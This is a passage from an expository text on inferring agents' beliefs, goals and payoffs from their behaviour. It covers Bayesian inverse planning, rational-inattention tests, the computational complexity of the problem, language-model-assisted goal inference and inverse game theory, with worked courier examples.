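Even when money is worth the same in every state, an observer who assumes the wrong beliefs can infer the wrong preferences. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

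Manski considers two kinds of proposer. One wants as much money as possible, and the other cares equally about both players' payoffs and maximizes their product. He combines each with three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. If the players are splitting 12 dollars, the best offers are as follows.

| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
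|---|---|---|
| It rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | 3 | 6 |
| It rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | 6 | 6 |
| It rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for the whole sum | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who sees an offer of 6 can't tell which kind of proposer made it without knowing what the proposer expected.

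### Inferring both together

Inferring an agent's beliefs along with its preferences requires a model of how the agent gets its beliefs and how it acts on them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built such a model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* and compared its inferences with people's judgements.

In one example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

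The model has three parts:

- The agent sees everything in its line of sight.
- It uses Bayes' rule to combine what it sees with what it believed before.
- It chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, according to how well they would serve its desires if its beliefs were right. Each step has a small cost.

This makes the agent's problem a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process in which the agent doesn't always know what state it is in. For a single action, the observer's calculation is:

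P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percept, old beliefs) × P(percept | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The percept is what the agent sees. The first factor is the usual inverse planning likelihood, except that the agent plans with its own beliefs instead of the true state. The next two factors describe how the agent formed those beliefs, and the last is the prior.

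A simplified version of the student's walk shows how inferences about his beliefs and desires affect each other. Suppose he is equally likely to prefer any of the three trucks, and equally likely to expect the Lebanese or the Mexican truck in the far spot. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Favourite | Expects in the far spot | Walks past the Korean truck | Turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Product |
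|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When the student has walked past the Korean truck but not yet turned back, the probability that he likes Mexican food best is 48%, and the probability that he expected the Mexican truck is 50%. After he turns back, these rise to 78% and 71%. By then he has seen what is in the far spot, so his decision to turn back depends only on which food he prefers. Turning back is still evidence about what he had expected, because someone who likes Mexican food best would have been more likely to make the walk if he expected to find the Mexican truck.

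### The food-truck experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations like this one. The layout, the trucks present and the agent's path varied. After each animation, they rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot.

In the second experiment, participants instead knew the agent's preferences but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer where the carts were from how the agent moved. The agent liked cart A best, then B, then C. Carts A and B could be closed. In one scene, the agent looks at the north spot, goes on until he can see the west spot, then returns north to eat. Most people inferred that B was in the north, A was in the west but closed, and C was in the east. If A had been open in the north, the agent would have stayed there, and if C had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the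 east. Altogether, 176 people judged 19 such scenes.

Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the agent already knows where every truck is. The second assumes that the agent doesn't mind how far he walks. The third uses only the agent's movements, such as whether he is heading towards a truck, and fits weights that turn those movements into ratings. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements on scenes that had not been used to fit it.

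| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first simple model assumes an agent who knows everything and has no false beliefs, so it was bound to do badly on beliefs. It also did worse on desires, because it can't explain why someone would walk round a building to reach a truck that isn't there. A long detour to look for a truck shows that someone wants it quite a lot only if walking takes effort, so the model that treats walking as effortless can't use this evidence.

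The movement model predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, but its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and varied little within them. It also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, whereas the full model used almost the same assumptions in both.

The correlation of 0.91 for desires comes mostly from differences between seven types of scene, such as those where the agent checks the far spot and comes back. Within a type, people's ratings of desire hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no relation to them. People's ratings of belief did vary with small changes in the layout, and the model partly predicted how.

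Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes because the agent's path didn't fit any rational plan, so the results don't show how well the model handles agents who behave strangely. As in the maze experiments, the correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when they walk to get food, so assuming rationality may give correct answers there. But they also suggest that observers may wrongly extend this assumption to areas where people plan badly.

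The second experiment also shows that an observer can learn about the world from an agent who knows more. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied when people think this is worth the cost. Participants played a treasure hunt in which they might need an amulet that only one of several wizards had. A computer-controlled player knew which one. At each turn, participants could pay a small cost to watch that player take one step, or a larger cost to move themselves.

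In Ying and colleagues' model, an observer infers another player's goal and beliefs, and keeps watching only while they expect to learn enough to make it worthwhile. The model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they actually watched. On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, but they watched for 7 when two more wizards made the other player's route harder to interpret. People stopped early if the other player was clearly after a treasure that didn't require the amulet the observer needed.

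### Telling beliefs and preferences apart

When an agent goes out of its way to find something out, it is probably uncertain, and the answer probably affects what it will do. At the first depot, shop B is 5 minutes away by the north road and 3 by the east road. Suppose that a courier who finds the east road closed has to turn back, which makes the trip 9 minutes, and that checking the road first takes half a minute. If the courier thinks the road is closed with probability p, the expected times to shop B are:

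- 5 minutes by the north road;
- 3 + 6p minutes by the east road;
- 3.5 + 2p minutes after checking.

Checking is best if p is between 0.125 and 0.75. A courier bound for shop A has no reason to check, because the north road is quicker whether or not the east road is open. So if a courier who plans well stops to check, the observer can infer that the parcel is for shop B and that the courier is unsure whether the east road is open. Turning north without checking is less informative, because the courier may be bound for A or may be almost certain that the east road is closed.

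This assumes that the courier wants the information only for the trip. In Baker and colleagues' model, too, the agent looks for information only when doing so would help it get what it wants. They point out that people also describe finding something out as a goal in itself, which the model doesn't represent. An observer using this method would misinterpret a courier who checks the road out of curiosity.

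An observer can also change what the agent is able to see, as with the notice that the east road is open, which would redirect only the misinformed courier. The same approach can separate the two explanations of the shop owner's behaviour if she fully accepts the probability stated in a forecast. If the forecast convinces her that the chance of a storm is exactly 2%, she should pay up to 0.20 for the ticket if money is worth the same to her in either state, and up to 1.83 if it is worth 11 times as much after a storm. The barometer couldn't separate these explanations because it changed her belief by a known factor from an unknown starting point. The forecast gives her a belief that the observer knows. Once the observer has learned how much she values money in each state, they can work out her original belief from the price she first paid for the ticket.

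The most direct way to learn people's beliefs is to ask them. Manski argues that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities, the form economic theories require, instead of assuming what people expect. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible because people trying to learn those probabilities face the same problems as economists, who often can't determine them.

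Research on education shows how much assumptions about beliefs can affect the preferences a researcher infers. One study assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier students who chose the same subject, whatever their own ability. Another assumed that students take their ability into account and predict their incomes correctly. Manski showed that if young people ignore their ability, a researcher who assumes otherwise may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care how much education will raise their earnings.

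Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked people for the probability that they will lose their job, be a victim of crime or live to a certain age. These answers can replace an assumption about beliefs or test it. But small errors in them matter when the event is unlikely. If the shop owner says the chance of a storm is 1%, her willingness to pay 50 for insurance implies a loss of 5,000. If she says 2%, it implies 2,500. Manski suggests letting people give a range when they don't have a precise probability in mind, which here would also give a range for the loss.

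Reported expectations also apply only to the situation the person was asked about. To predict what the shop owner will do after a change in the climate or the insurance market, the observer needs to know how she would form new expectations.

### What the agent notices

The agent in Baker and colleagues' model notices everything in its line of sight, but a real agent may look straight at a sign and not take it in. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, points out that ordinary records of choices don't separate what people want from what they perceive. For example, a driver may brake late for a cyclist because he didn't notice her.

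Economists often use models of rational inattention, in which an agent decides how much information to gather by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the time and effort involved. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a test for such agents that Caplin and Dean published in 2015. Krishnamurthy focuses mainly on sensors, such as a radar that adjusts how closely it examines a target, but the test also applies to people.

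The observer needs to know the true state on each occasion and what the agent did, but not what the agent saw. With enough repetitions, this shows how often the agent takes each action in each state. The observer also needs records from at least two environments with different rewards. The agent's behaviour is consistent with rational inattention if and only if some set of utilities and information costs satisfies two groups of inequalities:

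- **No improving action switches.** Whenever the agent takes an action, no other action would have given it a higher average utility across the occasions when it took that one. This checks that the agent makes good use of whatever it learned.
- **No improving attention cycles.** The agent can't increase its total utility by swapping the attention it pays in different environments, for example by looking as carefully in the first as it did in the second, and the reverse. This checks that the agent pays attention where it is most valuable.

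Suppose each morning either the north or the east road is jammed, with equal probability, and a sign at the depot shows which. Choosing the clear road saves 2 minutes on ordinary mornings and 10 on busy ones. The courier chooses it 70% of the time on ordinary mornings and 90% of the time on busy ones, whichever road is clear.

The courier passes the first check, because the road they choose is more often the clear one. For the second, the average saving is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 minutes on an ordinary morning and 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes on a busy one, a total of 10.4. If the courier swapped the two levels of attention, the total effort would be the same but the total saving would fall to 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8 minutes, so the courier is right not to swap them. A courier who was 90% accurate on ordinary mornings and 70% accurate on busy ones would fail the second check, because no assumption about how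 much effort attention takes could justify that pattern.

The same numbers put bounds on how much the courier minds the extra attention needed to go from 70% to 90% accuracy. The courier made that effort on a busy morning, when it saved 2 minutes, but not on an ordinary morning, when it would have saved only 0.4 minutes. So the courier must mind the extra attention as much as losing somewhere between 0.4 and 2 minutes.

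An observer who knows the disutility of attention can instead infer the other utilities. If the extra attention is as bad for the courier as losing 1 minute, choosing the clear road must be worth at most 5 minutes to the courier on ordinary mornings and at least 5 on busy ones. In both cases the test gives a range, and every value in the range explains the behaviour equally well.

Krishnamurthy warns that if the observer knows neither, any behavior passes the test, because an agent with no preferences between outcomes and no attention costs satisfies all the inequalities. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring the inequalities to hold by some margin, which rules out this trivial answer. But if the unit of utility is arbitrary, multiplying all the utilities and costs by a large enough number turns any small margin into a large one. The requirement therefore excludes explanations in which the two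 sides of an inequality are equal, but does little to help choose among the others.

The test also applies to an agent who keeps gathering evidence until it is ready to decide. The total cost of waiting replaces the cost of attention, and the observer doesn't need to know how long the agent waited.

The comparison between environments works only if attention takes the same effort in each. If the sign is easier to read on busy mornings, the courier's greater accuracy may not be due to the stakes. The test also assumes that the agent knows how common each state is, which is a form of the rational expectations assumption that Manski criticizes. Suppose the east road is the clear one on 80% of mornings, but the courier thinks both roads are clear equally often. After a quick look that is right 70% of the time, the courier takes whichever road looked clear. On 63% of the mornings when the courier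 goes north, the east road would have been quicker. An observer who knows that the courier only wants to save time will find that the courier fails the first check, but one trying to infer the courier's preferences may conclude that the courier likes the north road.

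## Why large scenarios are harder, and how to reduce the computation

The examples so far have involved two or three possible goals and a few possible beliefs, so an observer could check every combination. Suppose the courier now has a van, and a morning's round can include any of ten shops. The observer can reason the same way, but has to do much more computation and learns less from each turn.

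### How the cost grows

Inverse planning requires the observer to work out what the agent would do under each candidate goal, and to keep doing so as the agent moves. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, show that the cost grows in proportion to a product:

number of goals × planning budget × number of actions observed

With 20 goals, 50 actions and a planning budget of 1,000 search steps for each action, the cost is 1 million search steps.

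Doubling any one of these numbers only doubles the computation, but the number of goals can grow exponentially with the size of the scenario. If the round can include any combination of the ten shops, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rounds, and the number of search steps rises to 51 million. With 20 shops it would be 52 billion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this point to 2013 work on goal inference by Blokpoel and others. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own example, an agent with 9 to 11 lettered blocks could be spelling any of roughly 150 to 800 English words.

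When the courier makes all the deliveries on a single round, whether a turn makes sense depends on which other shops the courier still has to visit, so the observer has to consider whole combinations of shops. If the courier made a separate trip to each shop, the observer could judge the shops one at a time and would need only 20 hypotheses, two for each shop.

Unknown beliefs and planners multiply the number of hypotheses again. If the courier may wrongly think that any of four roads is closed, there are 16 possible sets of beliefs. If the courier may also be either a full planner or short-sighted, each round has 32 possible combinations of beliefs and planner. The observer must then simulate 32,768 hypotheses, which takes 1.6 billion search steps.

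The planning budget may also have to increase. Ten shops can be visited in about 3.6 million orders. A good route planner doesn't check them all, but 1,000 search steps may still be too few to find the best one. An observer who keeps the budget at 1,000 therefore assumes that the courier settles for a rough plan. If the courier plans carefully, the observer will calculate the wrong likelihoods.

Early actions serve many goals, and more computation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose all 1,024 rounds are equally likely at first, north is the better first turn for 900 of them, and the courier takes the better road 88% of the time. A turn north then raises the probability of each of those 900 from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 917, so the observer learns almost nothing despite having simulated the courier's plans for every round. The first stop is much more informative, because it rules out the 512 rounds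 that don't include that shop.

### What the complexity theorems say

A better method might avoid some of this work, but there is a limit to how much. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies the problem of working out what agents believe after a series of events. The observer starts with a set of situations, any of which might be the true one, and knows what each agent would consider possible in each situation. After seeing some actions, the observer has to decide whether a statement such as "the courier believes the gate is locked" is now true.

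They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known method for such problems stays fast as they get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The number of possibilities can multiply with every action. Suppose the observer sees the dispatcher phone the courier but can't hear the call. The dispatcher may have said that the gate is locked, that it is open, or something unrelated. One call leaves three possibilities, so ten calls leave 3^10, or 59,049. In van de Pol and colleagues' terms, each call is an action, and the three things that might have happened are its events.

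They then asked whether the problem becomes manageable if some of its features stay small. The table gives some of their results, which rest on standard conjectures in computer science.

| What stays small | Is there a fast method? |
|---|---|
| Events per action and number of actions | Yes |
| Events per action, number of agents, length of the statement, depth of nested beliefs and complexity of each event's conditions | No |
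| Number of actions, number of agents, length of the statement, depth of nested beliefs and complexity of each event's conditions | No |
| Depth of nested beliefs only | No |

Only the case in the first row was found to be manageable, though two combinations of features were left unresolved. It is manageable because four phone calls, each with three possible meanings, leave only 81 possibilities to check.

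The last row shows that the problem is hard even when the statement is about a single agent's beliefs about the world. This is surprising because people often blame the difficulty on nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks. Nested beliefs may still be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

These theorems are about the worst case, so they make it unlikely that one exact method is fast for every scenario, but a method could still be fast for most of the scenarios an observer meets. They also cover only beliefs, so they don't show how hard it is to infer goals. Van de Pol and colleagues point out that a formal version of a standard psychological test of false beliefs needed at most four events per action, but they don't know whether everyday situations are as simple. An observer can sometimes simplify a situation by ignoring events that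 couldn't affect the agent's choice, such as calls about next week's rota.

### People seem to consider only some plans

People infer goals in complicated situations without considering every plan. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) investigates which plans people consider. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting parts to assemble a product. The agent had to collect the types of part in a fixed order, but each type came in several colours and the grid held duplicates, so the agent could make the same product in many ways. After seeing the start of the route, participants rated how likely the agent was to be making each of four products.

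The researchers compared these ratings with two models. Full inverse planning evaluates every plan for each product. The plan-predictability model gives more weight to plans that an observer would easily predict from the route so far. In this model, those are the plans with the shortest remaining route. Across nine tasks, the correlation with the 47 participants' average ratings was 0.77 for full inverse planning and 0.92 for the predictability model.

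Full inverse planning matched people's judgments less well when the agent had more types of part left to collect (correlation −0.71). The predictability model showed no such decline. This suggests that people rely more on obvious plans when there are more possible plans to consider.

The evidence is limited because there were only nine tasks, which Nakahashi and Yamada designed so that the two models would favour different products. Some participants also matched full inverse planning better. The published formulas also seem to have two denominators swapped. They divide the probability of actions given a plan by a sum over plans, and the probability of a plan given actions by a sum over actions. If Nakahashi and Yamada calculated the results this way, their "full" model was not quite standard inverse planning.

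As in the maze experiments, agreement with people doesn't show that the answers are correct. Suppose the courier has found an efficient round that drives past the nearest shop at the start and stops there on the way back. An observer who considers only obvious rounds may see the courier pass the shop and wrongly conclude that it isn't on the list.

### Proposing goals from what the agent has done

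An observer can reduce the number of goals by considering only those that the agent's progress suggests. If the courier has just delivered to a bakery, and couriers who visit the bakery usually visit the café too, then rounds that include both are worth checking first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added this idea to Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which starts with a fixed list of goals. After each action, the new version works as follows:

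1. The observer proposes a few goals that would complete a subgoal the agent has already achieved.
2. For each new goal, the observer simulates the agent's plans from the beginning and calculates how well they explain all the actions so far.
3. The observer divides the resulting weight by the probability of proposing that goal.
4. The observer updates the older goals as before, then cuts the whole set back to its original size.

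The third step prevents the observer from counting a goal as likely just because it comes to mind easily. If the observer proposes one round four times as often as another, this step divides the weight of each copy of the first by four, relative to the second.

Checking new goals against old actions can take a lot of computation. If the observer proposes 20 new rounds after each of the courier's 50 actions and starts every simulation from scratch, the process takes about 26 million search steps, half as many as considering all 1,024 rounds. But the same rounds will often come up again, and the observer can reuse the earlier work. If only 60 different rounds come up, the process takes at most 3 million steps.

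Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on the block-spelling game, this time without a short list of words. The observer knew only that the agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. The observer proposed words by completing the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to follow others. The table compares this method with considering every word and with using the proposals alone, without inverse planning. Accuracy is the probability the observer assigned to the true word, averaged over the whole game, including the early stages when hundreds of words were still possible.

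| Method | Seconds per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 7.3 | 15.3% |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 2 words at a time | 0.08 | 17.7% |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 50 words at a time | 0.95 | 17.8% |
| Proposals alone, 50 words at a time | 0.003 | 14.6% |

An approximation shouldn't normally be more accurate than the calculation it approximates. The small advantage here may come from the measure, which gives higher scores to observers that concentrate probability on a few good guesses, or from a mismatch between the observer's assumptions and the 16 scenarios. More importantly, the method was about as accurate as considering every word and, when the observer kept only two words, took roughly a hundredth of the time. However, a single run with two words was unreliable. The probability assigned to the true word had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points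 between runs, compared with 5 points with 50 words.

A hundred people played the same game, typing as many guesses as they liked at each pause. The researchers measured how much the distribution of people's guesses overlapped with each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, considering every word scored 0.31, and proposals alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 when compared with each other, so all the models left out something about how people guess.

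The clearest evidence that people used inverse planning came from scenarios where an obvious completion would make the agent's actions irrational. In one, the agent put the letter m on top of the f. An agent spelling "fake" would have no reason to cover the f, and one spelling "make" would have no reason to put the m there, so "take" became more likely. People made this inference, but the model that used proposals alone didn't, and it was considerably less accurate than people in such scenarios.

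The main risk is that the observer never proposes the true goal. In one scenario the agent was spelling "chump", and its early moves suggested the more common words "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't propose "chump" until the last step, and neither did the combined method with two words at a time. The method that evaluated every word gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior.

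Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it can't raise the probability of a goal that the observer hasn't thought of. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the true goal, an observer who makes two proposals after each of 12 actions has a 79% chance of never considering it. With 50 proposals after each action, the chance falls to 0.2%. An observer without enough computation for that many could draw some proposals from a much broader list, especially when none of the current goals explains the agent's behaviour well.

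### Using a language model

Statistics about which subgoals go together are easy to collect for words, but an observer may have none for what people do in a kitchen or an office. A language model has learned something about such activities from text. AutoToM uses a language model to propose the goals and beliefs to consider. A language model can also estimate how likely each action would be under a given goal, which replaces the search for a plan.

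*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in this second way. For each hypothesis about a person's goal and beliefs, the model estimates the probability of each of the person's actions. As in ordinary inverse planning, the observer multiplies these probabilities and picks the hypothesis with the highest product.

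Large language models know more about the world, but small ones are easier to train for a particular task. Zhang and colleagues combined the two by multiplying the large model's probability for each action by a correction:

corrected probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

Suppose someone wants wine, and the large model assigns a 30% probability to her opening the fridge and 70% to her opening the cabinet. The small model assigned the fridge 40% before training and 60% afterwards. The correction multiplies the large model's probability for the fridge by 0.6/0.4 and its probability for the cabinet by 0.4/0.6. After rescaling, the fridge has a probability of 49%.

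They trained the small model on 1,000 simulated videos of household activities and tested the method on 600 questions about 134 other videos. The test videos showed a person looking for objects in an apartment and contained about 36 actions on average. The table shows how often each method answered correctly when it had both the video and a written description.

| Method | Questions about beliefs | Questions about goals |
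|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| Large model corrected by a trained small one | 87.1% | 76.9% |
| Best earlier system, which used a trained small model | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| Large model without the correction | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4V answering the questions directly | 55.3% | 34.7% |

The overall scores were 81.3% for the new method, 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people. The first figure seems to be the average of the scores on seven types of question, while the other two are averages over all questions. Averaged over all questions, the new method would score about 82%.

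The large model did much worse without the correction, so general knowledge was not enough for inferring goals. The training also seems to carry over somewhat, since the method still scored about 80% when Zhang and colleagues moved the questions to five other settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the newest models would answer such questions directly.

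The language model's estimates contain errors, and multiplying the estimates over many actions can make a small bias large. Suppose the model underestimates each action's probability by 10% under the true goal but gets it right under a rival goal. After 36 actions, the true goal's likelihood is too low by a factor of 44. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a consistent misunderstanding of how people behave would not. Under certain assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected model can differ from a large model trained directly on the task, but the bound doesn't limit how far either model differs from the person in the video.

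This method also doesn't reduce the number of goals. For the courier's 1,024 possible rounds and 50 actions, the observer would need more than 51,000 estimates from a very large model. The method is best suited to comparing a few hypotheses when planning is hard to simulate. The observer could use a proposal method to choose those hypotheses.

### Inferring goals as programs

Some combinations of subgoals have a simple description. If the courier delivers to every shop north of the river, a short program that selects shops by their location can describe the goal in this town and in others. A list of the shops doesn't show what they have in common, and it is useless in another town. The program specifies what the agent is trying to achieve and leaves the route to a planner, whereas the programs in ROTE specify what the agent does.

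In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) used such programs to help a robot learn tasks from one to three demonstrations. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns goals, the order in which to achieve them, and any constraints. For example, a program for putting utensils in a pot in size order finds the utensils in the scene, sorts them by size, and calls the planner to put each one in the pot.

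There are infinitely many programs, so the observer can't list them all. A language model that can also interpret images writes an initial set, a planner scores them, and the language model revises them using the scores and information about what went wrong. After several rounds, the method returns the program with the highest score. The score depends on three questions:

- **Does the demonstration achieve the goal?** If it doesn't, the program gets a probability of zero.
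- **Was the demonstrator's strategy sensible?** The planner generates other strategies for the same goal and checks whether they would have been better. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct route was available.
- **Is the program specific enough?** If a demonstrator keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, a program that requires this should score higher than one that doesn't, provided the mug probably wouldn't have stayed upright anyway.

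For the second question, the method accounts for the number of good ways to carry out a strategy, not just the best one. Suppose one strategy has a cost of 5 but only one in 100 attempts to work out its movements succeeds, while another has a cost of 6 and every attempt succeeds. With a beta of 1, the first strategy's effective cost is 5 + ln 100, or 9.6, so the method predicts that the demonstrator will choose the second.

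For the third question, suppose only 2% of the efficient ways to move the mug to the coaster keep it upright throughout. Seeing it stay upright then favours the stricter program by 50 to 1. If 90% of them keep it upright, the same observation favours the stricter program by only 1.1 to 1.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks of rearranging shapes on a tabletop. Some depended on position and order, while others also required counting or conditions, such as moving the circles only if there was a triangle. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene, with and without the planner's scores.

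| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position and order, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Position and order, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Counting and conditions, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the programs. Without the scores, the language model could not reliably identify which of its explanations fitted all three demonstrations. In four tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the right program in 75% of trials after one demonstration. Its success rate in new scenes was 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three, but only 10% after three without the planner's scores. Four tasks are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

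As with the word game, the language model may never propose the right program. In the simulated tasks, the method identified the intended task as well as people did only when a correct answer among its five best programs counted as a success. An observer would therefore do better to keep several programs than to rely on the highest-scoring one. The weights are also less trustworthy as probabilities than those in the word game, because the method doesn't correct for how often the language model proposes each kind of program.

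Requiring the demonstration to achieve the goal makes sense when someone is teaching a robot, but it would give zero probability to the true goal of a courier who is still on the road or who tried to reach a shop and failed. An observer who wants to predict an unfinished plan would instead have to measure how well the actions so far advance the goal.

### Choosing the level of detail

An observer can also save computation by describing the scenario more coarsely. A map of junctions is usually enough to infer which shop a courier is heading for, and simulating the acceleration of the courier's van would add a lot of computation for little benefit. But a coarse description can leave out the details that distinguish two goals. If the courier tries to push a crate and then gives up, the observer needs to know the courier's strength and the crate's weight to judge what the courier was trying to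 do.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using animations of two agents in a simple physical world. Each agent might want to reach a corner, move an object there, approach the other agent or interfere with the other's goal. Each agent had 36 possible goals, which gives 1,296 pairs of goals before the observer considers how strong the agents are or whether they are friendly.

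The physics-based model, SIMPLE, generates a hypothesis about both agents' goals, strengths and relationship, simulates the resulting movements and compares them with the animation. It then uses what happened during a stretch of time where the two differ to generate a better hypothesis. The symbolic model also uses inverse planning, but it describes the scene with general statements about the agents and objects and ignores forces and collisions.

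On 100 test animations, 200 people identified the agents' goals correctly 78% of the time and their relationships 89% of the time. SIMPLE's correlation with people's judgements was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while every other model scored below 0.6. The researchers knew the true goals because the animations came from a simulator, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement with people.

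The symbolic model did well at recognizing that two agents with unrelated goals were neutral towards each other, but in the same animations it identified their goals only 35% of the time. Seeing two agents move towards different objects is enough to judge that they aren't interacting, while working out what each agent wants to do with its object can depend on whether the agent is strong enough to move it.

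Physical detail also helped when two agents pulled the same object in different directions. A neural network trained on examples never identified the agents' relationship correctly in these scenes, often classifying it as cooperation because the agents and the object moved together. SIMPLE identified the relationship correctly 91% of the time, but it identified the agents' goals in only 59% of such scenes, compared with 76% for people. SIMPLE often couldn't tell whether an agent wanted the object for itself or only wanted to keep it from the other agent.

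Ying and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPLE requires a lot of computation, because it runs many simulations for each round of proposals. Extra detail can also introduce errors. SIMPLE gives a hypothesis a lower probability the further its simulated path is from the real one, so it may give the true goal too low a probability if the agent goes round an obstacle on the left and the simulation goes round on the right. A symbolic model that recorded only which object the agent reached would treat the two paths as the same.

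An observer can check every candidate with a coarse model, then recheck the best ones with a detailed model. For the courier's ten shops, a rough map might allow a planning budget of 100 search steps per action instead of 1,000. Checking all 1,024 rounds over 50 actions would then take 5.1 million search steps. Rechecking the best 20 with the detailed map and the full budget would add 1 million, for a total of about an eighth of the original 51 million. If the rough map leaves out something important, such as a bridge too low for the van, the observer may discard the true round before the detailed check. Including a few rejected rounds in that check would give the observer a chance to notice the mistake.

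## Inferring the utility functions of players who respond to one another

For most of the agents so far, the best plan depended only on what they wanted and on their surroundings. When agents affect one another, each agent's best plan also depends on what the others will do. Game theorists call this situation a game. They call the agents players, and they call the utility a player gets from an outcome a payoff. In inverse game theory, researchers try to infer the payoffs from how the players act.

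Suppose a courier drives an overloaded van and an inspector wants to stop it. Each morning, each of them chooses the north road or the east road without seeing the other's choice. The inspector gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same road, and the courier gets 1 if they choose different roads. In each case, the other player gets 0.

### What equilibrium play reveals

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better on average by changing only their own policy. If the inspector always went north, the courier would always go east, and the inspector would then do better by going east too. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, taking each road half the time.

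Now suppose a bonus doubles the inspector's payoff for a stop on the north road to 2. In equilibrium, the inspector still goes north half the time, because the courier's payoffs haven't changed and the courier is willing to mix the two roads only if the inspector is equally likely to be on either. The bonus changes how often the courier goes north. If the courier goes north with probability q, the inspector's average payoff is 2q on the north road and 1 − q on the east road. These have to be equal in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector would always choose the better road and the courier would avoid it. So q is 1/3.

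| Inspector's payoff for a stop on the north road | Inspector goes north | Courier goes north |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |

An observer can learn about the inspector's bonus only by watching the courier. If the inspector gets 1 for a stop on the east road, the payoff for a stop on the north road is (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that the courier goes north. If the courier goes north on 33 of 100 mornings, the estimated payoff is about 2, although sampling error leaves a range from about 1.4 to 3.2.

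This inference assumes that the courier knows about the bonus. A courier who hadn't heard of it would keep going north half the time, and the inspector would then do best by going north every day.

### Sets of payoffs that fit

The calculation also assumed that the inspector wants to stop the van. Equilibrium requires only that the two roads are equally good for the inspector. They would also be equally good for an inspector who wanted to avoid the courier and disliked a meeting on the north road twice as much as one on the east road. The same frequencies would still be an equilibrium, so they don't show whether the inspector is trying to meet the courier or avoid them.

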